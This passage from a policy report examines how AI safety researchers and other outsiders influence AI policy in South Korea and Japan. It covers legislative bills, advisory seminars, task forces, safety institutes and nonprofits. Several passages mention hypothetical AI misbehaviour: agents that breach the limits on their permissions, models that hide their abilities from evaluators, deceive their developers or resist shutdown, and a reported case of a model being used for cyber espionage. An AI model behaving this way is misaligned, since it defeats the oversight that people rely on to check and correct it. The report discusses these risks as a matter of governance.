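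Such limits restrict the damage an agent can do, whether the cause is a bug, a hacker's hidden instruction or a model that has learned to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers who worry about loss of control often recommend similar limits, because the limits help even if nobody can tell whether a model's goals are safe. But an agent that can find unknown flaws in software might also find them in the software that limits its permissions. The approach is therefore less reliable for the most capable agents than for ordinary ones.

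The idea resembles the action plan's note on agents from four months earlier, so the committee's work may have influenced the bill. Kim Hyun could also have taken the idea from security engineers, who have long advised giving any program only the permissions it needs. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service made a similar proposal in November, too late to have prompted the bill.

안 names no outside expert behind either bill. On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with the Assembly's science committee and two were still open for public comment. Kim Sung-won's bill, then four days old, was probably one of the two. It is unclear how far the bills have progressed since then. An Assembly official expected the review to consider the views of industry and users, so safety researchers could ask to contribute too.

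### A seminar on slowing down

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies publicly warned that AI could advance beyond human control. Their warning started a debate about slowing AI development. The Strategy Committee held a seminar on the question in Seoul on 1 October, and iNews24 reported the positions of four speakers.

Choi Dae-seon, a professor who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that neither the Act's category of high-impact AI nor its category of advanced AI, defined by computation, was enough to manage the risks of frontier models, whose range of uses and unpredictability were growing quickly. He wanted the government to consider both technical and legal responses.

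The high-impact category is a poor fit for frontier models because they are not limited to a single field. The same model can write a cover letter and search for flaws in a power company's software. The compute category covers models in general but does not sort them by what they can do. Choi's criticism therefore applies to the structure of the Act, and lowering the threshold would address only part of it.

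Lee Han-ul, vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, said that South Korea needed to be able to evaluate and control the risks of AI models independently, while also cooperating with other countries. His company would presumably benefit from more spending on such work, but the argument is still good. Without its own evaluators, the government would have to rely on what developers told it, and the leading developers are abroad.

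Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the Korean AI developer Upstage, opposed slowing AI development in South Korea. He said AI was moving past superintelligence towards systems that evolve by themselves, and that a slowdown would make the country's gap with the large foreign companies permanent and increase its dependence on them. He wanted South Korea to acquire self-evolving technology first and only then consider safeguards and a slower pace, in line with other countries.

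His argument against slowing down alone is strong. A pause by South Korean companies would do little to reduce the danger from American or Chinese models, and would leave the country with fewer experts who understood them. But his argument does not rebut the case for slowing down together, which many supporters of a slowdown want. A country without a leading model can still support an agreement among those that have one, as many countries without nuclear weapons have done with treaties on nuclear testing.

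Kim Sung-hoon's proposal to develop self-improving AI first and add safeguards later is harder to defend. Researchers fear that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, since each version might be harder to understand than the last. Safeguards added after such a system exists may come too late. Kim could reply that nobody can design good safeguards for a technology they have never worked with. That would be a reason to study self-improving systems in small, closely watched experiments, but it wouldn't justify postponing the safeguards.

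Ha agreed with Kim on speed and partly with Lee on safety. According to ETNews, he accepted that advances in AI had increased the risks but thought it more important to find a way for South Korea to become a leading country. He called the ability to build safe frontier AI essential. The newspaper summarized the committee's approach as not slowing down, with verification and control improving even faster than the country's own models.

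The seminar clearly gave outside safety experts access to policymakers. Choi criticised the law in front of the vice-chair of the body that coordinates AI policy, which no researcher on catastrophic risk is known to have done in Japan. It is more doubtful that the experts influenced policy. Ha's support for verification matches what Lee asked for, but the government had already promised continuous evaluation of advanced AI in the February plan. Ha may simply have found Lee's position easy to accept because it did not require anyone to slow down.

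### The legislative framework of November 2026

The committee had a chance to act on Choi's criticism five weeks after the seminar, at its third full meeting on 6 November. About 60 people attended, including ministers, private-sector members and heads of agencies, and they approved a framework for future AI laws. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the framework.

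The committee wanted a framework because legislators were filing so many bills. In the 29 months to 19 October 2026, they filed 477 that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, or about 4.7 times as many a month. The bills cover subjects from medicine to schools, so the count measures how far AI has spread through politics, not interest in safety.

According to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, the framework has four principles: 

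- build AI legislation around the AI Basic Act
- fill the legal gap on defence and national security
- make the rules more predictable for companies
- respond at once when AI causes harm

Under the committee's approach, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. The committee made an exception for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, and allowed for separate laws in areas such as AI data centres.

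The framework fits the form of Kim Sung-won's and Kim Hyun's bills, since both would amend the AI Basic Act, but it fits their content less well. Both bills would add duties for companies, while the committee wants to clarify existing standards instead. The framework guides ministries, and legislators can still propose what they like. Its main effect may be on how strongly the science ministry supports or opposes a bill in the Assembly's committee.

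The fourth principle is the most likely basis for stricter rules. The committee wants quick legislation if the misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. This condition is close to the one in the Japanese Diet's resolution, under which a risk must also appear first. The committee's condition is narrower in one respect because it refers to misuse, so a ministry could argue that the principle did not apply if a model caused harm without anyone misusing it.

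The national security exemption could also cause confusion. A separate law would cover exempt systems, such as military targeting software. Kim Sung-won's bill is about commercial models that could threaten national security, and the AI Basic Act does not exempt those models. A new security law might cover both, but one limited to the state's own systems would not cover a model like Mythos.

### The superintelligence task force

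At the same meeting, the committee decided to set up seven task forces. Three report directly to Ha and deal with the national response to superintelligence, opportunities for young people, and international cooperation. The other four will work on cyber resilience, culture, training data, and combining Korean AI models with Korean chips.

The superintelligence task force, which sits under a senior official, is to find ten tasks by June 2027 to add to the action plan so that South Korea is ready for an age of superintelligence. In Japan, by comparison, the only recorded remark about preparing for AGI at the expert panel's November 2025 meeting was a brief one by Akiko Murakami.

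"Response" in the task force's title could mean working out how people would keep control of systems more capable than themselves, or making sure that South Korea has such a system before its rivals. The government's earlier plan for a superintelligence institute suggests that the task force will at least consider the second meaning. The balance between the two will probably depend on who its members are. The committee planned to settle the members, targets and timetable of all seven groups during November and start work at the end of the month, but the members' names do not appear to be public yet.

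Choi would be an obvious candidate, as would other researchers who study how to evaluate or control advanced models. If the members come mainly from companies that build AI, the ten tasks are more likely to be about chips, data and talent. A mixed group could still disagree usefully, as the October speakers did, if it had more time than one seminar to work through its differences.

The task force on cyber resilience has a more definite job and an earlier deadline. By March 2027 it must produce a system for diagnosing the security of AI and at least three scenarios for complex failures at AI data centres, including how to recover from them. Officials will be able to check whether it has done this. They can also easily count ten ideas for the action plan, but the count won't show whether those ideas would make superintelligence safer.

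### Security and loss of control

Most of the new proposals treat powerful AI as a security problem, which has helped people worried about catastrophic risk. A 27-year-old software flaw is easier to explain to a legislator than a theory about a future machine's goals. The security framing also appeals to politicians who dislike regulation, as the bill by Kim Sung-won, a member of a conservative party, shows. It also brings in agencies with money and staff that a university research centre doesn't have.

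Many of the measures would also work against both dangers. Fixing software flaws leaves fewer openings for any attacker, whether a criminal gang or an AI acting against its users' wishes. Limiting agents' permissions and recording their actions also help against both. An independent team that can test a model for hacking skills has much of the equipment and expertise needed to test for other dangerous behaviour.

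But the two concerns lead to different conclusions about how fast to develop AI. If the danger is a foreign attacker with a better model, the natural response is to build a better one at home. The action plan accordingly calls for a Korean language model for cybersecurity and more investment in "offensive" AI security technology that predicts threats. For someone who fears losing control of AI, another country racing to build more capable models, even for defense, may add to the danger. At the October seminar, the committee accepted that the risk had grown but still ruled out a slowdown.

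Security work can also reduce outsiders' access. The spy agency leads the work on AI and weapons of mass destruction, with good reason, because a detailed public account of how AI could help make a virus would be dangerous. But academics will find it harder to check work they cannot see. The action plan offers some protection by limiting the agency's role in the private sector to helping ministries that ask for it, and by requiring the agency to report its activities and budget to the Assembly. The plan also opens the red-teaming of public AI to private security firms and ethical hackers, so a company like AIM Intelligence can take part, but a researcher who studies whether models deceive their developers may not be able to.

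So far, the focus on security has done more to strengthen defences than to draw attention to whether people can control AI. The evaluation plan that the science ministry and Korea AISI have to finish by the end of 2026 will show whether that changes. If they test only whether a model can help an attacker, a model could pass even though it hides its abilities from evaluators or resists being switched off. Adding tests for such behaviour would cost little compared with building the evaluation system itself, and the government could do it without changing its mind about slowing down AI development.

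## Informal routes to policymakers in both countries

Outside experts can also reach policymakers without a seat on an official body, by speaking to a party's study group, working with a safety institute, lobbying through a nonprofit or joining an international panel. These contacts rarely produce minutes, so there is less evidence of them than of the hearings and consultations.

### The Liberal Democratic Party's AI subcommittee

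Japan's Liberal Democratic Party has a subcommittee on AI and web3 (internet services built on blockchains). Its members hear from speakers for several months, then publish a white paper in which they address most requests to a named ministry. The party leads the government, so ministries have good reason to take these requests seriously.

The Liberal Democratic Party's latest white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, published on 19 May 2026, credits the subcommittee's earlier papers with several results, including the AI Promotion Act. The party has an interest in claiming credit, but there is some evidence for the claim. Members of the subcommittee's working group wrote the February 2024 draft on legal governance five months before the government set up the study group.

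That draft raised the need for companies whose AI is especially important to society to report on how they are organised to keep it safe. The Act does not require such reports, but the subcommittee has now asked the Cabinet Office to keep considering a requirement.

Naoto Ikegai, Jun Okada and Keiji Tonomura, who helped write the draft, are still in the working group. Its other four members are a former chief officer of the Digital Agency, a researcher at a geopolitics institute, a lawyer in private practice and a lawyer who runs a company. Judging by their jobs, none of the seven works mainly on catastrophic risk. Ikegai and Okada also sit on the government's expert panel, so these two legal experts advise both the party and the cabinet.

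### Whom the subcommittee heard

An annex to the white paper lists 26 agenda items from October 2025 to April 2026. Many speakers came from ministries or companies such as NTT, Google, Sakana AI, TikTok, Visa and Palantir. Akiko Murakami of J-AISI spoke about strengthening the institute. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke about the arrival of AGI and Japan's opportunities. No agenda item's title mentions alignment or loss of control.

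Koichi Takahashi, who heads the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), was almost certainly one of the speakers on 16 April 2026. The subcommittee listed Koichi Takahashi as a professor at Keio University, and AI Safety 東京, a Tokyo seminar group, gives the ALIGN head's affiliations as ALIGN, RIKEN and Keio. He may have brought up alignment, but the list shows only that Japan's best-placed alignment researcher had access to the governing party's legislators and that they invited him to talk about data centres for AI agents.

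Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had much better access. On 29 October 2025 he visited Prime Minister Takaichi, with the minister for AI strategy present, and signed J-AISI's cooperation agreement. He also spoke to the subcommittee that day. The agenda covered Anthropic's vision of responsible AI, as well as its products and plans for the Japanese market. Takaichi thanked him for cooperating on safety and said she hoped for more investment, which an alignment nonprofit can't offer. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a paper from early 2026 on the party's proposals, describes her remarks.

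Anthropic's published findings may have mattered more than the visit. In November 2025 the company reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude for cyber espionage, with the AI doing most of the work. The Cabinet Office gave a full page of its paper to this and earlier attacks. The party's subcommittee cited the same case, along with Claude Mythos, to argue that Japan urgently needed better defences. This is one of the few safety findings from an outside organisation that can be traced into Japanese policy papers. The subcommittee also asked the government's cybersecurity office to keep collecting the safety reports that AI developers publish.

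### Severe risk in the white paper

The subcommittee went further than the study group on severe risk. It warned that malfunctioning agents could cause serious and widespread harm to people's lives and to national security, and that the government had few effective tools where existing laws did not apply. It also rejected the usual practice of starting work on a law only after a serious accident. The Diet's 2025 resolution and South Korea's November 2026 legislative framework both provide for action only after a danger has appeared.

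Two of its requests would matter for catastrophic risk:

- **Penalties:** The Cabinet Office should consider stronger measures, including penalties, against unscrupulous companies that ignore requests made under Article 16 of the Act.
- **Audits and containment:** The communications ministry should lead international talks on auditing especially powerful models at the right time, and on containing any that become a threat. The subcommittee linked this to faster progress towards AGI.

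The second request comes close to what researchers who study loss of control want, but it is one sentence in a 42-page document and concerns talks between countries, not Japanese law. The rest of the white paper is mostly about robots, chips, electricity, defence, schools and the use of AI in small firms. The subcommittee touched on alignment in a short passage on "AI sovereignty", where it wanted people to be able to compare what different models maximise and which values they prioritise. But it treated this as a matter of national independence, not of keeping AI under control.

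Ikegai is a likely source of the request for penalties. He had raised the weakness of Article 16 at the expert panel's April meeting, and less than six weeks later the subcommittee, whose working group included him, made a tougher version of his argument. The Diet's earlier, similar request may also have prompted it. Still, few other outsiders in Japan can be linked this closely to a request for stricter rules.

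The cabinet adopted its revised AI Basic Plan eight weeks after the white paper. Both documents call for "responsible agile governance", but this may not reflect the white paper's influence, because the government had been using similar language for years. The government also did not commit itself to penalties.

### A proposal and the government's reply

The subcommittee's emergency proposal of December 2025 on J-AISI is easier to follow, because the Cabinet Office set out its response point by point.

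| The party's request | The government's response |
|---|---|
| Expand J-AISI from 30 to 60 staff at first | Takaichi set a goal of about 200, as in Britain |
| Have every ministry lend staff | Takaichi told two ministers to recruit from all ministries, industry and universities |
| Allow higher pay than civil servants receive | The economy ministry and J-AISI's host agency to adjust the pay rules |
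| Make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for J-AISI | Cabinet Office to consider the necessary change in the law |
| Hold an AI summit in Japan soon | Government to aim for 2028 or later |

The first two rows are weak evidence of the party's influence. Takaichi gave her instructions on 19 December, the date on the subcommittee's proposal, so her staff and the party had probably coordinated beforehand. The government is using 8.8 billion yen (about US$55 million) from a supplementary budget to strengthen J-AISI, compared with 380 million yen the year before. The proposal did not produce this money, since the subcommittee was already asking ministers to spend that budget properly. The requests on pay and joint responsibility are better evidence because they do not appear in Takaichi's instructions.

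Even here, the outsiders' role is unclear. The subcommittee had heard from Murakami and Cabinet Office officials about J-AISI three weeks before it made the proposal. Officials may have used the party to ask for things they already wanted, as often happens in many governments. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in writing that J-AISI lacked the staff and equipment to evaluate models itself and did not check them for deliberate malfunctions or hidden backdoors.

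The same paper shows that the Cabinet Office knew about public funding for alignment. Officials described a fund of about 3 billion yen that the British and Canadian institutes launched in July 2025 for research on keeping AI in line with human values. The officials' plans for the 8.8 billion yen cover cyberattacks, the safety of Japanese-language output, agents, robots and a study of how to evaluate frontier models before release, but they include nothing similar to the fund. The Diet had asked for alignment research about half a year earlier.

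### Scientists and legislators

The Engineering Academy of Japan also started a series of dialogues with legislators in December 2020, because it thought that academics had far less say in policy in Japan than in other major countries. The seventh meeting, in June 2023, was about how to spread the use of AI. Seven members of the two governing parties attended, according to *進む科学者集団の AI活用議論* (2023), an account of the event. Most of them had worked in research or in a ministry, so they would have been a good audience for a technical talk on the dangers of AI.

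South Korea's National Assembly has a newer group for the AI transition. At its launch debate on 26 October 2026, Ha Jung-woo of the Strategy Committee said that the transition's success would depend on regional industry, and regretted that central policies often did not reach local firms (ETNews). A safety researcher could ask to speak at a later meeting, but the group, like its Japanese counterparts, began with an interest in AI adoption.

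### J-AISI as a go-between

J-AISI offers outsiders a more regular route. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute lists several ways in which it works with them:

- partnership agreements with five public research bodies, including RIKEN and NICT
- a working group of more than 30 organisations on robots, health care, data quality and certification
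- a task force of about ten companies that suggests improvements to its evaluation tool
- meetings with experts on AI security, which 11 IT industry groups have joined

J-AISI and the economy ministry also run the group that updates the government's AI Guidelines for Business, so an outsider who persuades J-AISI's staff can influence the guidelines fairly directly. The guidelines are voluntary, but companies and ministries use them.

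Most of the partners J-AISI describes are companies, industry associations and public institutes, but university researchers also have some ways to contribute. In May 2025, for example, J-AISI helped organise a session on the safety of large models at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Such a session can inform J-AISI about research, but it does not necessarily give the researchers a say in policy. The National Institute of Informatics made datasets for safer Japanese-language output, and J-AISI passed them on to other countries under its own name.

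Outside researchers can also reach policymakers through secondment. Some of J-AISI's roughly 30 staff also hold posts at RIKEN or at the agency that hosts the institute. Takahashi works at RIKEN, so an alignment researcher there could plausibly take a part-time post at J-AISI. Better pay would make full-time jobs there more attractive. Researchers who took those jobs would gain influence but lose some of their freedom to criticise the government.

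Japanese officials regularly present safety as a way to increase AI use. Saito (2026), in *AISIへの期待*, a Cabinet Office talk to J-AISI's working group, began with 2024 figures showing that 27% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. Tsuruoka, an economy ministry official, spent much of a talk at a safety symposium on industrial competitiveness. Murakami (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, described J-AISI's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, though the institute's roles include preventing AI from threatening lives or national security. Murakami is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO, according to slides from 2025. J-AISI is likely to be more receptive to outsiders who offer tests that companies can use than to those who want to delay a release.

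### Korea AISI and the public's worries

Korea AISI's head, Kim Myung-joo, gave an interview to ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026, shortly before the institute's second anniversary. Kim said that a state that has decided to become an AI society must give its people somewhere to discuss new worries. He wants the institute not only to test systems before release but also to record harm, find the causes and stop it from happening again.

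The institute and the science ministry appointed 80 members of the public as "AI safety keepers" on 12 November. They report errors and dangers to the institute, which checks the reports, uses them in its research and shares them with the companies concerned. The institute also plans to open a website, in early 2027 at the earliest, where anyone can report a risk and get information or a referral to the right agency.

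These projects suit people who have seen something go wrong, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. They are less useful to a researcher who expects future models to deceive their evaluators, because there may be no incident to report. Kim did talk about agents acting in ways their users had not intended. He wanted people to approve actions that are hard to reverse, and other AI systems to monitor agents as they work.

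Outside specialists may have more influence as evaluators. Kim said the institute could not do every safety test itself, because testing whether a model helps make dangerous chemicals requires different expertise from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted. He wanted specialist companies to do some of the tests. The institute has already evaluated models in the government's programme for home-grown AI, and it helped test AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed them.

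However, Kim said that developers do not invite Korea AISI to test a model just because it wants to, and that the institute would have to obtain access through diplomacy and new rules. It also can't approve or block a release. Even if an outside researcher convinces Korea AISI that a foreign model is dangerous, the institute may be unable to examine it.

### What the nonprofits can show

In June 2024, ALIGN's early goal was to make alignment and safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months (Takahashi, 2024). The network hoped to become a hub linking government bodies, laboratories and foreign nonprofits.

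When that period ended at the end of 2025, it was hard to say how far ALIGN had succeeded. The Diet's request for alignment research would be a striking success if ALIGN suggested the wording, but no public record shows that it did.

The other evidence of ALIGN's contacts comes from people close to the field. In *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, Kadoi reported that representatives of J-AISI, the AI Governance Association and ALIGN had all said at a symposium celebrating ALIGN's founding that they wanted to work together. This is good evidence that the three groups met but weaker evidence that they cooperated, because speakers at a launch event tend to be polite about their hosts, and J-AISI's report for 2025 does not list ALIGN among its formal partners.

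Some of the groups' other work is not aimed directly at policymakers. ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which started in January 2026, grew out of a manifesto that called for humans and AIs to live together and avert catastrophic risks. Its supporters have held roundtables and collected signatures. AI Safety 東京 mainly runs a weekly seminar. Such work can train future advisers and make the subject more respectable, but it is unlikely to appear in ministry minutes.

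Among outside groups in South Korea, the rights groups that wrote to the Assembly in 2024 have the clearest record of lobbying on AI. They were still active on 6 November 2026, when a coalition of civic groups held a forum in Seoul titled "Stop the runaway AI" (Digital Justice Network). Despite the title, the afternoon's two discussion tracks were about AI's public role and accountability, and the published programme listed no policymakers. The Strategy Committee approved its framework for AI laws on the same day.

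There is no public sign that a Korean nonprofit focused on catastrophic risk has briefed legislators on the AI Basic Act. The best-documented contact is the Strategy Committee's October seminar, where Choi Dae-seon spoke as the head of a university research centre.

Nonprofits may still have had influence that the public record does not show. A researcher who explains alignment to a legislator's aide over coffee leaves no record, and the aide may not remember the source when drafting a resolution months later. Groups also have more reason to publicise meetings that went well than briefings that nobody followed up, since donors and volunteers want results. The public record therefore probably leaves out some contacts and overrepresents the successful ones.

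### International panels and the G7

The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI includes one member from each country. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Yutaka Matsuo for Japan and Juho Kim, who studies how people interact with AI at the Korean university KAIST. Matsuo already chairs Japan's expert panel, so he can bring the UN panel's conclusions directly to the officials who write the AI Basic Plan. But the UN panel gives Japanese safety researchers no new way to influence their government, because Matsuo was already the government's most prominent adviser.

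Yoshua Bengio, one of the UN panel's co-chairs, also leads the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries review research on the dangers of advanced AI, including misuse and loss of control. The Liberal Democratic Party's subcommittee did not cite the report in the 2026 white paper, although it quoted Legg on the scale of the coming changes and relied on Anthropic for evidence of cyberattacks. Someone probably has to raise a scientific review with policymakers in person for them to consider it.

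The network of safety institutes has had a more practical effect. Its members test models together, and J-AISI has led work on how well safety tests carry over between languages. Kim Myung-joo hopes that foreign governments will accept Korean test results, so that companies need not repeat similar tests in each country. The network can also spread a change of emphasis. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" in its institute's name with "security", and the United States replaced it with "standards and innovation". Japan's Cabinet Office noted both changes when it explained how it would strengthen J-AISI. In December the network replaced "safety" in its own name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

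The G7's Hiroshima Process brought guidance on severe AI risks to Japanese companies. Its 2023 code asks developers of the most advanced systems to consider whether a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or could copy itself. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business tell companies that work with such systems to follow the Hiroshima principles. A Japanese developer that consults the Hiroshima documents will therefore find dangers that the ten broad elements of the December 2025 guideline do not spell out. South Korea is not in the G7, and international influence there probably came through the Seoul summit and foreign compute thresholds, which most likely inspired Article 32.

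In 2016, Takaichi took a set of AI principles to the G7 that included human control of AI. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, writes that the communications ministry kept this principle, called controllability, in its 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers. Controllability is not among the seven principles for AI in society that the government published in 2019 or the ten in the current AI Guidelines for Business.

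Yoshinaga, a law and policy scholar at Keio University, suggested reviving the principle of controllability as AI systems become more autonomous. The government's revised plan of July 2026 moves in that direction by promising to build control functions into the design of AI, though nothing shows that Yoshinaga's article prompted this. Takaichi, who proposed the principle, is now prime minister and chairs the AI Strategic Headquarters, so anyone who wants it back in Japan's guidelines can remind her of her proposal.
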